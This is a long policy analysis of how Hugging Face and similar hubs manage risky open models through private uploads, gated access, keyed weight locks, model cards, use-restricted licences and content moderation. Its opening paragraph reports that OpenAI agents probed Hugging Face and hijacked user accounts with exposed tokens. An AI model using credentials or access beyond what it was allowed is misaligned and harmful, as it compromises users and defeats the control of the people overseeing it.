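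CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hijacked some users' accounts as early as May, and OpenAI acknowledges that agents used tokens that people had left exposed online. Uploaders can reduce that risk by replacing their tokens, as Hugging Face advised after the July intrusion. But they can't protect the host's own keys, so a team with a very dangerous model should encrypt it before uploading it or keep it off the hub.

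### Asking an uploader to make a flagged model private

Hosts can also use the private setting after someone complains about a public model. Hugging Face's 2023 list of responses to high-risk models includes asking the uploader to make the model private. The next item on the list is disabling access, which suggests that Hugging Face considers the request milder.

Making a model private works well for an honest uploader. Suppose a university publishes a model for sorting job applications and a user finds that it marks down women. Making the model private stops new downloads from that page as effectively as deleting it would, but the university keeps its files and history and can look for the cause. If it fixes the problem, it can publish the model again.

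Keeping a model private depends on the uploader's cooperation, because the uploader controls the visibility setting and can make the model public again. If the uploader refuses to cooperate, the host can still impose stronger sanctions.

Making a repository private also hides useful information. When Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, it left the page and the discussion up, so people who found a copy elsewhere could still read the warnings and criticism. If Kilcher had made the repository private, they would have found an error message. For a notorious model that people have already copied, blocking downloads and keeping the page up seems better than making the repository private.

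### Should risky research models start out private?

The best argument for starting with a private upload is that a team cannot take publication back. If it waits two weeks and finds nothing wrong, it has only delayed the release. With a private upload, Hugging Face's staff could have debated GPT-4chan before anyone outside had a copy.

Keeping a new model private at first is also normal practice. Replicate's *Private models* recommends it for all new models, so that their makers can test them before other people find and use them. Hugging Face's paid AutoTrain service trains a model on a customer's data and keeps the model private until the customer decides to share it.

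The main argument against private uploads is that a small group of reviewers misses problems. Hugging Face argues that people from many backgrounds need to examine models, because harm often falls on minorities and depends on context. Four English-speaking colleagues may never notice that their model insults people when it writes in Tamil. Uploaders also choose their own reviewers, and may pick people likely to approve. An independent researcher may have no reviewers, in which case a private period delays the release without improving it.

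A private default would do little to stop someone determined to publish. Kilcher wanted an audience and could have changed the setting in seconds. A mandatory waiting period would be harder to evade, but the host would need to know which uploads were risky. With millions of models on the hub, it would have to rely largely on what uploaders declared.

Starting with a private upload makes most sense when the makers already know the model is harmful, as with the slur generator, because they don't need many users to discover the harm. It is less useful against unintended bias, which may appear only when many different people try the model. A short private test can still catch the obvious failures, provided the team sets a date for deciding what to do next.

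These arguments rest on how the setting works and on individual cases, not on measurements of its effect. Hugging Face's list of responses doesn't include figures for how often it asks uploaders to make a model private, how many agree, or how many people have already downloaded the model by then. To measure the effect of starting private, someone would have to compare similar risky models that did and didn't start private, and count how many their makers fixed or abandoned before release. Hugging Face is in the best position to do this, because outsiders can't see the models that never became public.

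## Gated access: who is let in and what the gate prevents

A team that decides to publish a risky model can still require each visitor to request access before downloading the files, as Hugging Face briefly did with GPT-4chan. Large companies such as Meta now gate models this way.

### What the visitor submits and the uploader sees

To request access to a gated model, a visitor logs in and clicks a button agreeing to share their username and email address with the uploader. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, uploaders can add fields to the request form, such as a company name, a country, a menu of intended uses or a checkbox where the visitor promises non-commercial use. Each request covers one person, so a university can't apply once for a whole department.

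By default, approval is automatic, and visitors get the files as soon as they submit the form, whatever they wrote on it. If the uploader switches to manual approval, visitors wait until the uploader accepts or rejects them, and anyone rejected can't ask again. Uploaders can also screen people elsewhere and use a script to send the decisions to the hub. When Meta first released Llama 2, for example, people had to apply on Meta's website.

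The uploader can download a list of applicants, with their names, email addresses and application times, and can later withdraw anyone's access. Withdrawing access blocks further downloads but doesn't remove files the person already has. The uploader controls only the page, although Hugging Face tells uploaders they have "full control" in both modes. Under automatic approval, the uploader learns who someone is only once that person can start downloading.

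An automatic gate therefore mainly records who requests a model rather than keeping people out, as Young accepted when he put one on his edited OLMo-2 models. An uploader who discovers a bias or a security hole can use the record to write to everyone who asked for the model. If the form included terms, the uploader can also show which accounts accepted them. The form probably deters some casual visitors as well.

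The record is much less useful for tracing a leak. If 500 people download a gated model and a copy appears on another site, the model's uploader cannot tell which of them leaked it, because they all received identical files.

Gates also expose honest users, because a researcher who wants to study a hateful model has to give its maker an email address. Oakden-Rayner received abuse for criticising GPT-4chan, so a cautious researcher might well use a throwaway account, which would make the record of who accessed the model less accurate.

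### How common gating is

Gated models make up a small share of what people download from Hugging Face. Four annotators with computer science backgrounds manually checked whether heavily downloaded models required visitors to accept conditions or supply information. The percentages below weight their answers by downloads, using Hugging Face's internal records. Those records cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025, but the annotators checked only the popular ones.

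| Share of downloads | To 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor accepts conditions | 0.0% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Visitor accepts conditions and shares information | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Both kinds together | 0.0% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 3.6% |

Gating was more common in 2025 than in the earlier years as a whole, but slightly less common than in 2024. A few popular model families, such as Meta's gated Llama models, can change these totals a lot.

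The figures count downloads rather than models, so the share of models with a gate could be higher if gates deter people from downloading. The annotators' form also had no category for automatic or manual approval, so the figures don't show how many uploaders refuse anyone access. A hate-speech generator or an adapter for one woman's face is unlikely to be among the hub's most downloaded models, and how often uploaders gate harmful models is still unknown.

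### Copying the rules for medical data

In KCramer's thread, Oakden-Rayner proposed a much stricter gate, a register modelled on archives of medical data. Applicants would describe their research and sign an agreement on how they would use the model. She also mentioned MIMIC, a collection of intensive-care records whose users must first pass a course in human research ethics. She wanted this approach to become the template for sharing any model that could cause harm.

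The research description is the only requirement that gives a reviewer grounds to refuse someone. It is easy to fake, because a person planning to flood a forum with hate speech can claim to be building a hate-speech detector, which requires the same file. The ethics course mainly helps people who already mean well.

The signed agreement may be the most useful part of gated access, if there is someone to enforce it against. Medical archives often require the researcher's institution to sign as well, and an institution that breaks the terms risks losing access for its other staff. Users of a model hub agree to the terms as individuals and risk losing only their accounts.

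At present, the uploader reads the applications for access. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user had obtained the model from Meta's site but was rejected on the hub. The user was told that Meta's employees decide and that Hugging Face does not normally intervene.

Moving the vetting of applicants to the host would take a lot of staff. If 1% of the hub's 3 million models needed their applicants vetted and each drew ten applications a week, the host would have 300,000 applications a week to review. Even at five minutes each, which is barely enough time to check that an applicant exists, this would take 625 full-time staff.

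In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access to AI systems. Teaching models would be open to everyone, more capable research models would require registration and identity checks, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems. National AI safety institutes or a standards body would publish the criteria and conditions. Uploaders would not have to write their own rules, but someone would still have to apply the published ones to each applicant.

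Vetting looks feasible only for a small number of models. Oakden-Rayner's phrase "potential to produce harm" covers nearly every model that generates text or images, so vetting would need a much narrower test, such as whether the model does something dangerous that no public model already does.

### How people get past a gate

The simplest way through a manual gate is to lie on the form. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart appealed against a rejection by giving a university affiliation and a research purpose in robotics. Both may well be true, but a reviewer couldn't confirm either from the post. Meta has the resources to investigate such claims, but a volunteer who uploads models in their spare time can at best ask for a university email address and search for the applicant's publications. That search doesn't help much if the applicant has used a real researcher's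 name.

The hub checks visitors' locations for uploaders who want to keep out people from the European Union, but it relies on the visitor's IP address, which a virtual private network can disguise.

Hugging Face's *Gating Group Collections* describes a paid feature that lets an organisation approve someone once for a whole set of models, including any it adds later. Someone approved for a harmless model could therefore get access to a riskier one later without another review.

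Many people don't need to deceive anyone to get a gated model, because an ungated copy is available elsewhere. In *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a forum user complained of a long wait for access to several Llama models, and the first person to reply suggested finding someone else's ungated upload. When GPT-4chan's new gate gave one would-be researcher an error, another user posted links to a mirror. Honest users also turn to these copies when a gate is slow or works badly.

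The best-known failure of a manual gate happened outside the hub. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It gave them to researchers it approved case by case, under a licence that banned commercial use. About a week later someone posted a link on 4chan to a copy on BitTorrent, where downloaders share files directly with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. By mid-March hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. That July, Meta released Llama 2 to nearly anyone who accepted its terms.

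A leak was likely because the risk grows with the number of people approved. If each of n approved users independently has a probability p of passing the files on, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a thousand, an invented but fairly optimistic figure, that chance is about 5% with 50 users, 63% with 1,000 and over 99% with 5,000. Better vetting lowers p, but a popular model will have many approved users, and a single leak is enough to let the files spread beyond them.

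A manual gate can still delay the spread of a model and keep it from people who won't look for a copy. This helps somewhat when the model has a small audience, like the slur generator that a filter team might share with two other laboratories, but very little when thousands of people want the model.

### Verified access for researchers

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes keeping most models open but restricting downloads of the few that exceed set safety thresholds and would still clearly benefit science. Developers would let only researchers with checked credentials download these models. The proposal follows the example of dbGaP, a US archive of genetic data, and UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers. Approved users would also have to meet security standards, which is sensible because a thief can leak a model as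 easily as an approved user can.

Özcan and colleagues say that developers would have to pay for the checks, monitoring and infrastructure, but do not estimate the cost. A large laboratory could afford it. The scheme would also shut out capable people without institutional backing, who do a good deal of the work on open models.

A developer can't monitor or take back a model once someone has downloaded it, even if that person is a verified researcher. Toh and Jain also make this point, but in their summary of the access tiers they credit the middle tier with "monitoring and revocation where gated". That is true of a hosted model but not of a gated download.

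Özcan and colleagues also suggest sandboxes, where researchers experiment on the developer's or a university's computers without receiving the weights. The slur-filter team's reviewers could use a protected endpoint in a similar way. Sandboxes suit critics less well if the developer can see every test, and people who study how to make safeguards harder to remove may need to alter the weights themselves.

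### Locking part of a model with a key

A developer could also let everyone download the weights but lock some of the model's abilities. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) built small "tiered language models" that work this way. The same weights behave like an ordinary model without a key and like a more capable one with it.

The key is a list of swaps for the user's software to make. The software might exchange one small unit in layer 2 with a matching unit in layer 9, and so on for about 5% of the model's weights. The swaps change the weights' positions but not their values. Earlier researchers had trained models to reveal hidden abilities when the prompt contained a password, but an attacker could recover those abilities with a little further training.

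The training has two stages:

1. The model learns from public text in both arrangements. The swappable 5% of weights learn only from the keyed arrangement, so the public model learns to rely on the other 95%.
2. The developer freezes the 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data, in the keyed arrangement only. This stage minimises L + βR, where L is the keyed model's error on the private data, R is how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were, and β sets how heavily drift counts.

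El Feghali and colleagues tested this with harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. They trained a model with 650 million weights on Spanish text, and it improved at Spanish only with the key. After they taught it to follow instructions, its win rate in a comparison judged by another AI model rose from about 50% to over 85% with the key, while the public version's fell to about 15%. A model with 180 million weights memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly but recalled none of them without the key. Training took roughly 5% more computing than usual when the keyed arrangement was used in every twentieth step.

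They then attacked the model that had memorised the biographies. Retraining the public version on half of the biographies for 100 passes revealed nothing about the other half. Applying a random part of the key achieved almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of it. The sizes of the weights partly indicated which ones were swappable, but not how to rearrange them.

These results are promising for protecting secret facts but provide less evidence about skills. All three attacks targeted the biographies, which an attacker could not have learned anywhere else. An attacker who wants a Spanish-speaking model can ignore the lock and train the public version on Spanish text. An attacker can do the same with hate speech, since Kilcher's training data was a free archive. The lock would therefore be most useful for knowledge that is hard to get elsewhere.

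El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that their models are far smaller than leading ones, that they have no mathematical proof that the lock is secure, and that a determined attacker could try cleverer searches for the key. The developer also has to plan the lock before training, because rearranging a finished model's weights ruins the model, so someone uploading a fine-tuned variant of an ordinary model can't add a lock.

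The key would take up about 13 kilobytes for the 650-million-weight model and about 540 kilobytes for a model with 200 billion weights. El Feghali and colleagues count this small size as an advantage because it makes keys easy to distribute, but it also makes them easy to leak. The LLaMA files ran to over 200 gigabytes, whereas an approved user could email one of these keys. Everyone who had already downloaded the weights could then unlock them, and the developer could not change the lock on those copies. The developer would therefore still have to vet applicants for the key.

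## Model cards and use-restricted licences: warning users and binding them

Most of the models people download from Hugging Face are not gated. An uploader can still warn users about a model's flaws in the model card and forbid certain uses in the licence. Neither the card nor the licence prevents a download, and people who modify and re-upload a model often omit both.

### What a card should tell users

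Margaret Mitchell, then at Google, and eight colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) reprints their suggested headings, which cover intended uses and users, out-of-scope uses, ethical considerations, and test results for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, such as older women. Hugging Face's standard template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but uploaders can leave it blank.

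Suppose a team uploads a model that flags abusive comments on a forum. Its card could carry either of these warnings (the figures are invented):

| Empty warning | Useful warning |
|---|---|
| This model may contain biases and give inaccurate results. Please use it responsibly. | We tested the model on 2,000 harmless comments. It wrongly flagged 4% of the 1,800 in standard American English and 19% of the 200 in African American English. Don't let it delete comments or suspend accounts without a human check. We haven't tested it in other languages. |

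A generic warning is true of nearly every model, so it can't help anyone choose between two of them. With a useful warning, a moderator knows which comments to recheck, and another researcher can repeat the test. For a model that generates text or images, a useful card would list which innocent requests produce slurs or sexual images, and how often.

Model cards tend to be vague about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that safety sections often rely on phrases such as "may generate harmful content", without explaining what the developers tested or how the model failed.

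### How many cards mention bias or limits

The best-known count, in *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), is now old. It covered the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a card, and those models received 90.5% of all downloads. Of the card sections on uses, only 8.1% discussed misuse or unsuitable uses. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe and colleagues, 2024) covered about 159,000 models. It found little disclosure of bias, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026).

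Newer studies use different samples and methods. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 model cards on how thoroughly they covered each topic. Chae and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded open models on 11 January 2026 and searched their documentation for words linked to particular risks. Erfan and colleagues used a program to collect whatever documentation it could find for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and sort it into standard fields.

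| Study | Sample | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards, 2022 | A section on limitations | 17.4% |
| *AI Transparency Atlas* | 100 cards | Any treatment of bias and fairness | About 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most downloaded models, 2026 | A word linked to harmful bias | 36.6% |
| Chae and colleagues | The same 500 models | Fields specifically about safety | 75.2% |
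| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models, 2026 | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| Erfan and colleagues | The same 97,940 models | An assessment of safety risks | 9.8% |

These figures can't show whether cards have improved since 2022. The 16.7% may also be too low, because the program that Erfan and colleagues used misses things. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which can't be right, since Liang and colleagues had already analysed many such sections in 2022.

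The best recent figure for bias is the 36.6%, or 183 of 500 models. It probably overstates how many models come with useful warnings, because a card that says the model "may contain biases" could count the same as one with test results for each group. *AI Transparency Atlas* likewise found that cards often treated bias superficially when they covered it at all.

Some developers document their models much more fully than others. Chae and colleagues found many risk-related words in Meta's and Google's model cards, but few in those of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. Among the top 500 models, the number of downloads barely predicted documentation. Popularity seems to matter over a wider range, since Liang and colleagues found limitations sections in 39% of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models.

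In the data of Erfan and colleagues, 181 of 1,648 text-to-image models (about 11%) had documented limitations, a lower share than the average for all models. This is worrying because people use such models to make sexual images of real women, and because the sample excludes models with 100 downloads or fewer, which would include many small adapters.

### Bias that nobody intended

When a model is built to offend, a warning on its card adds little, because users can tell as much from its name and first few replies. Anyone who tried GPT-4chan, for example, could confirm its card's warning within a minute. Deciding whether to share such a model at all is harder than deciding whether to add a warning.

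A popular model that makes mistakes far more often for one group is a different problem, because most of its users see it working well. In the invented example, the comment filter wrongly flags 72 of the 1,800 comments in standard American English and 38 of the 200 in African American English, an overall error rate of 5.5%. A card that gave only the overall rate would look respectable, but readers could not tell from it that harmless comments in African American English were nearly five times as likely to be flagged. Liang and colleagues found that the evaluation sections of real cards tended to report results for the whole test set, which can hide errors concentrated in one group.

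The gaps in real systems can be far larger. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Those programs weren't on a model hub, but the same test works on any classifier and is easier to run on one the auditor can download. Gebru helped write the proposal for model cards a year later, which probably helps explain its emphasis on combinations of groups.

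Biases also pass from a base model to its variants. Liang and colleagues quote the card for a variant of BERT, an older language model from Google, which warns that the model "may have the same biases embedded within the original BERT model". The warning is honest, but users have to check BERT's own documentation to learn what those biases are. If the uploader has trained the variant on new data, even that documentation may be out of date.

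Users could report a filter like this one to Hugging Face as an ethical issue, but somebody has to notice the bias first, and users rarely seem to raise the subject. For *When Models Meet Users*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read a random sample of 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on the hub. Four threads concerned bias or content moderation, and 137 concerned access and licensing. They had excluded models whose discussions were mainly political, so the true share of threads about bias or moderation may be somewhat higher.

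The shortage of complaints is weak evidence that the models are fair. Those who post on the hub are mostly developers trying to get a model running, and people whose comments a filter wrongly deletes may never learn which model it used. The model card is therefore often the only control on this sort of bias, and the developer who should write the warning would first have to test for the bias.

### How a use-restricted licence works

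Open-source licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let people use a model for any purpose. A use-restricted licence also lets them copy and change it, but only if they avoid the uses it forbids. BigScience, the research project that built the language model BLOOM, bans using its models "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Google's terms for Gemma ban content that promotes hatred and, as of 2025, sexually explicit content such as sexual chatbots.

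These lists vary, although many share the same wording. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) describe a website they ran that builds a licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional bans. People used it to generate 308 licences in 14 months. The researchers also found use restrictions on 12.1% of models on Hugging Face, apparently counting only the roughly 650,000 with a licence. Ordinary open-source licences covered 61.5%.

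Briefly worded bans can be hard to apply. Taken literally, the word "disparage" in BigScience's licence would cover a rude poem about a politician. Supporters of open-source software have a more basic objection. They argue that people should be free to run software for any purpose, and that a developer who restricts its use is no longer offering open source.

The licence usually requires anyone who shares the model to pass on its terms. If a student publishes a fine-tuned version of Gemma under the 2025 terms and a hobbyist uploads a quantised copy of it, both must give anyone who downloads their files a copy of Google's agreement. If either leaves it out, the next user may never learn that Google prohibits certain uses.

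Enforcing a licence normally falls to whoever granted it, usually the developer of the base model. A woman who receives abuse written with BLOOM is not a party to BigScience's licence, and neither is the host, although the host can remove a repository under its own rules.

The developer's legal position depends on whether copyright protects the weights. If it does, a user who breaks the terms has no permission to copy the model, and the developer can sue even if the user never agreed to them. Otherwise, the developer has to show that the user accepted a contract, which is difficult when the user got the file from somebody else. Chae and colleagues doubt that weights qualify for copyright, because it requires a human author, but no court has settled the question. They add that US courts have been sceptical of linked terms that users had no clear reason to notice. A download gate that records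 acceptance helps the developer show that a user saw the terms and agreed to them.

A use policy that the developer publishes separately from the licence is weaker still. Alibaba releases most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 but has a usage policy on its website that the model cards and licences don't mention. Since Apache 2.0 already gives people broad rights to use the model, the policy may have no legal force. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined. Only 106 of the 500 (21.2%) had a use policy that the card or licence mentioned.

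The EU's AI Act gives developers another reason to avoid use restrictions. It requires developers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build on them, but it largely exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they are among the most powerful. A licence that forbids certain uses doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, so a developer whose licence bans harassment could lose the exemption.

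### How terms get lost

Licences often change when people modify and re-upload a model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared 320,065 pairs of a model and a variant made from it on Hugging Face. The variant had a different licence in 15% of the pairs. Most changes loosened the terms, and changes from Gemma's licence were most often to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no list of forbidden uses. Some of these changes may be legitimate, for example where the original developer agreed to new terms, but it is hard to believe that most are.

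Warnings can also be lost when someone modifies a model. Laufer and colleagues found that a variant's card was about half as long as the original's on average, and that about 30% of variants' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone who retrains the comment filter with a standard tool may therefore publish it with a card that lists the training settings but omits the 19% error rate.

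Developers drop more of the licence terms when they build models into software. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) matched popular models with the GitHub projects whose code loads them. They estimated that 35.5% of the 362,424 links between models and projects broke the model's licence. In 85% of those cases, a project with a permissive licence used a model with AI-specific terms. Only 0.4% of the projects that used models with AI-specific terms kept that type of licence.

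The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how the researchers interpreted the licences. It fell to 3.2% when they applied the European Commission's compatibility rules, which don't cover AI-specific licences. Their own rules are better suited to models but may overcount. A project can use a permissive licence for its own code and still include the model's terms in a separate file. Many projects also contain only the model's name and download the weights from the hub when run, and it is debatable whether they pass on the model at all.

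Carelessness probably explains much of the loss. MIT, Apache 2.0 and similar licences require little more than keeping the licence text and a copyright notice. Yet *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) found that 95.8% of models labelled with one of these licences didn't include the text. Even when a model's licence paperwork was complete, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. People who overlook such simple requirements are unlikely to pass on a long list of forbidden uses.

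There is much less evidence of people doing what the licence terms forbid than of people dropping the terms. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 25 of the 98 uncensored models behind a set of web applications were used in breach of their licences, but the terms breached were limits on commercial use. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence prohibited it.

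A developer has few ways to discover a breach. A program can scan public code for a model's name, but it can't detect whether the finished software writes customer emails or threats. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking" and suggest fingerprints in the model or watermarks in its output, which might at least identify the model behind a piece of text. The developer would still have to find the person responsible and decide that a lawsuit was worth the cost. A volunteer who shares models as a hobby will hardly ever do so, which supports Gorwa and Veale's description of hosts' reliance on licensing as "potentially unsustainable".

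### Whether warnings and terms change behaviour

Liang and colleagues ran an experiment on what happens when a popular model gets a proper card. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 models that had almost no documentation. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change in 92 similar models that got no new card:

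effect = (change in models with new cards) − (change in models without)

They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. In the first batch (26 models), downloads rose by 2.2% with a new card and 2.4% without one, so the estimated effect was practically zero. In the second (16 models), downloads rose by 29% with a new card and didn't change significantly without one. The American Thanksgiving holiday may have depressed the first result, and the samples were small.

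So detailed cards, if anything, attract users. That is welcome for ordinary models, but it gives no reason to think a fuller card would deter people from using a harmful one. The experiment measured only downloads, so it can't show whether anyone who read about a limitation avoided the unsuitable use or added a human check.

Chae and colleagues treat the effect of cards, use policies and licences on misuse as an open question. They propose comparing misuse rates across models with better and worse documentation, and running experiments on developers. The comparison would be tricky because a company that writes careful cards probably trains its models more carefully too. Experiments look more promising. Researchers could give two groups of programmers the same biased comment filter, show one group the empty warning and the other the useful one, and count how many in each group let the filter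 delete comments automatically.

Critics of compulsory disclosure point out that people often ignore nutrition labels and privacy notices. Chae and colleagues answer that model cards are for technically capable developers, who are better placed to use them. That is a fair reply for a programmer choosing a comment filter, but it is less convincing for someone using a Space, who may never open the card. It also doesn't help with harassers, because a warning that a model produces vicious insults makes the model more attractive to them.

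Licences influence some people, such as Young, who kept his edited Gemma-2 models private because of Google's terms. But he was a researcher publishing under his own name, and an anonymous uploader has less to lose by ignoring the terms. An uploader who prefers to obey them can start from a model under Apache 2.0 instead.

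## The host's rules and how they are enforced

An uploader can avoid a licence's bans by starting from a model whose licence has none, but the host's own rules cover everything on its site, and the host can enforce them without suing anyone. Hugging Face's current content policy, dated April 2025, contains a long list of bans. It gives staff a wide choice of responses but few criteria for choosing between them.

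### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face applies one list of "Restricted Content" to models, datasets, Spaces and comments, and its staff can act immediately on clear breaches. ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy* quotes rules that ban harassment, terrorist content, and anything that promotes discrimination or hate speech or glorifies violence. They also ban publishing other people's private details, all sexual content involving minors, and sexual content "created without explicit consent". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* quotes a further rule against deceptive content such as phishing and disinformation.

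Hugging Face could have cited the hate speech rule against GPT-4chan if the rule had existed in 2022. But the list is poorly suited to unintended bias, because the uploader of a model with such bias isn't promoting discrimination. Gorwa and Veale observe that "promotes", a common word in the 2023 version of the list, seems to cover both a model's purpose and its use in practice, so a moderator could argue either that a biased model breaks the rules or that it doesn't.

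ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* quotes the two rules that deal with hacking. One bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". They appear alongside bans on cryptomining and on trading rewards for likes, so they were probably meant for people who abuse the hub or hide viruses in files, not for models that will write a virus for anyone who asks.

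Hugging Face emphasises consent more than any other principle. In its 2023 explanation of the policy, it applied consent both to what users see on the site and to how models represent people's identities. This gives staff a clear reason to act against an adapter that generates nude images of a particular woman without her consent. The principle is less help with a malware generator, which doesn't depict anyone.

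Even for models of real people, it has become unclear what the rule prohibits. In August 2023, the list of prohibited content included anything "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover even a flattering adapter of a singer. 404 Media, discussing the bans on deceptive and sexual content, notes that people can use such a model lawfully and that it produces sexual images only if someone asks for them.

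According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, Hugging Face isn't limited to its list and "may also moderate other types of Content in response to evolving challenges". Some flexibility is sensible, but uploaders can't tell in advance what this clause might cover.

In November 2025 eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms after the regulator raised concerns about compliance. The new terms require uploaders to reduce the risk of child sexual exploitation and pro-terror material. eSafety says this duty binds all account holders, which suggests that it isn't limited to Australia. Hugging Face must enforce it when it learns of a breach or risk a fine of up to A$49.5 million, according to AAP's *Nudifying AI deepfake tools used by students blocked*.

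For an image model, the "appropriate steps" the policy requires might include removing pictures of children from the training data or testing the finished model. The duty probably matters most after something goes wrong, when staff can remove a model because its uploader took no precautions, without having to show what the uploader intended.

### From a report to a sanction

If a woman uses the report button on the Hugging Face page of an adapter that makes sexual images of her, her complaint opens a public discussion. Reports of rude comments are more private because they go directly to Hugging Face's moderators.

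Staff also act on private reports about repositories. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a Hugging Face employee, no-mad, told the owner of a Space that the company had received such a report and found forbidden material in the Space's gallery. The page went offline, but the owner could still open and edit it. The employee asked the owner to remove the material or add safeguards, then reply so that staff could restore the page.

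This is a reasonable way to treat an honest owner, and it suits a Space, where the owner can change what visitors get. It works much less well in the woman's case, because nobody can repair an adapter whose whole purpose is to make nude images of her, and other people can download it while staff negotiate with its uploader.

When a report is public, Hugging Face asks the repository's owner to make reasonable efforts to deal with it. Moderators can close the discussion if it becomes abusive. Reports are subject to the content policy, according to ConductAtlas, so staff could act against someone who files malicious ones.

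The measures below come from the current policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority*, and from Hugging Face's 2023 list for high-risk models.

| Measure | What changes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Request to modify the content | The uploader edits the files, card or app | The uploader can refuse |
| Adult-content tag | Visitors see a warning before the page | Anyone can click past it and download |
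| Lower visibility ("unranking") | The model loses its place in trending lists and feeds | People with the link can still download |
| Request to add a gate | Visitors must ask for access or accept terms | Anyone who gets in can copy the files |
| Request to make the model private | Outsiders can't open the page | The uploader can make it public again |
| Disabled access or removal | New downloads from the repository stop | Earlier copies still work |
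| Account suspension or closure | The user loses access to everything in the account | The user may return under another name |

The current policy doesn't name the gate or the private setting, but its list of measures is open-ended and includes "restricting interactions". Staff don't have to start with a mild measure, and ConductAtlas found no criteria for moving to a harsher one. The policy also doesn't give a notice period before suspension or a deadline for answering complaints about moderation.

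An uploader who disagrees with a decision can email the company's legal department or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. Copyright disputes have a firmer timetable. If an uploader files a valid counter-notice, the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action, ConductAtlas reports. The policy sets no comparable timetable for a woman complaining about sexual images.

GitHub helps uploaders contest copyright claims in ways that Hugging Face's appeal route does not. In October 2020 it removed a popular program for downloading online videos at the request of the US recording industry, then restored it after a public outcry and legal advice. It also set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. By September 2023 it had offered to connect uploaders with legal help in more than forty cases, according to Gorwa and Veale.

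### The adult-content tag

Hugging Face's label for sexual and violent material is "Not For All Audiences". An uploader adds it in the model card's settings. Other users can propose it, but the uploader must accept the proposal. Under the current policy, staff can add it themselves after a report.

ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging* quotes Hugging Face's description of what the tag does. Visitors to a tagged page see a message, which they can click through. Users can also turn these messages off in their account settings. The tag doesn't lock the files, so it doesn't stop programs from downloading them.

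The tag is useful for a lawful model that draws nudes, because it lets visitors avoid pictures they don't want to see. When the model depicts a real woman, the tag still protects only visitors and gives her no say in whether the model exists.

Anyone can count tagged models, because the tag is part of the public model card. But the share of uncensored chat models with the tag would be hard to interpret, because Hugging Face created it for unwanted sexual and violent content, and a chat model that helps with tax fraud may produce neither.

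### How GitHub and Civitai arrived at their rules

GitHub had to deal with harmful tools before large AI models were common. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Hackers were already exploiting the flaws, but Microsoft had released a fix, and security researchers normally publish such demonstrations once a fix is out. Some suspected that GitHub was protecting its owner, Microsoft.

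GitHub then drafted a rule against malware tools that support ongoing attacks. After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower one aimed mainly at people who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. The current version, in GitHub's *Acceptable use policies*, bans content that directly supports an active attack and causes technical harm. GitHub's *Active malware or exploits* says the company will "assume positive intention" when people publish tools for security research. GitHub may restrict access to such a tool only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack in progress.

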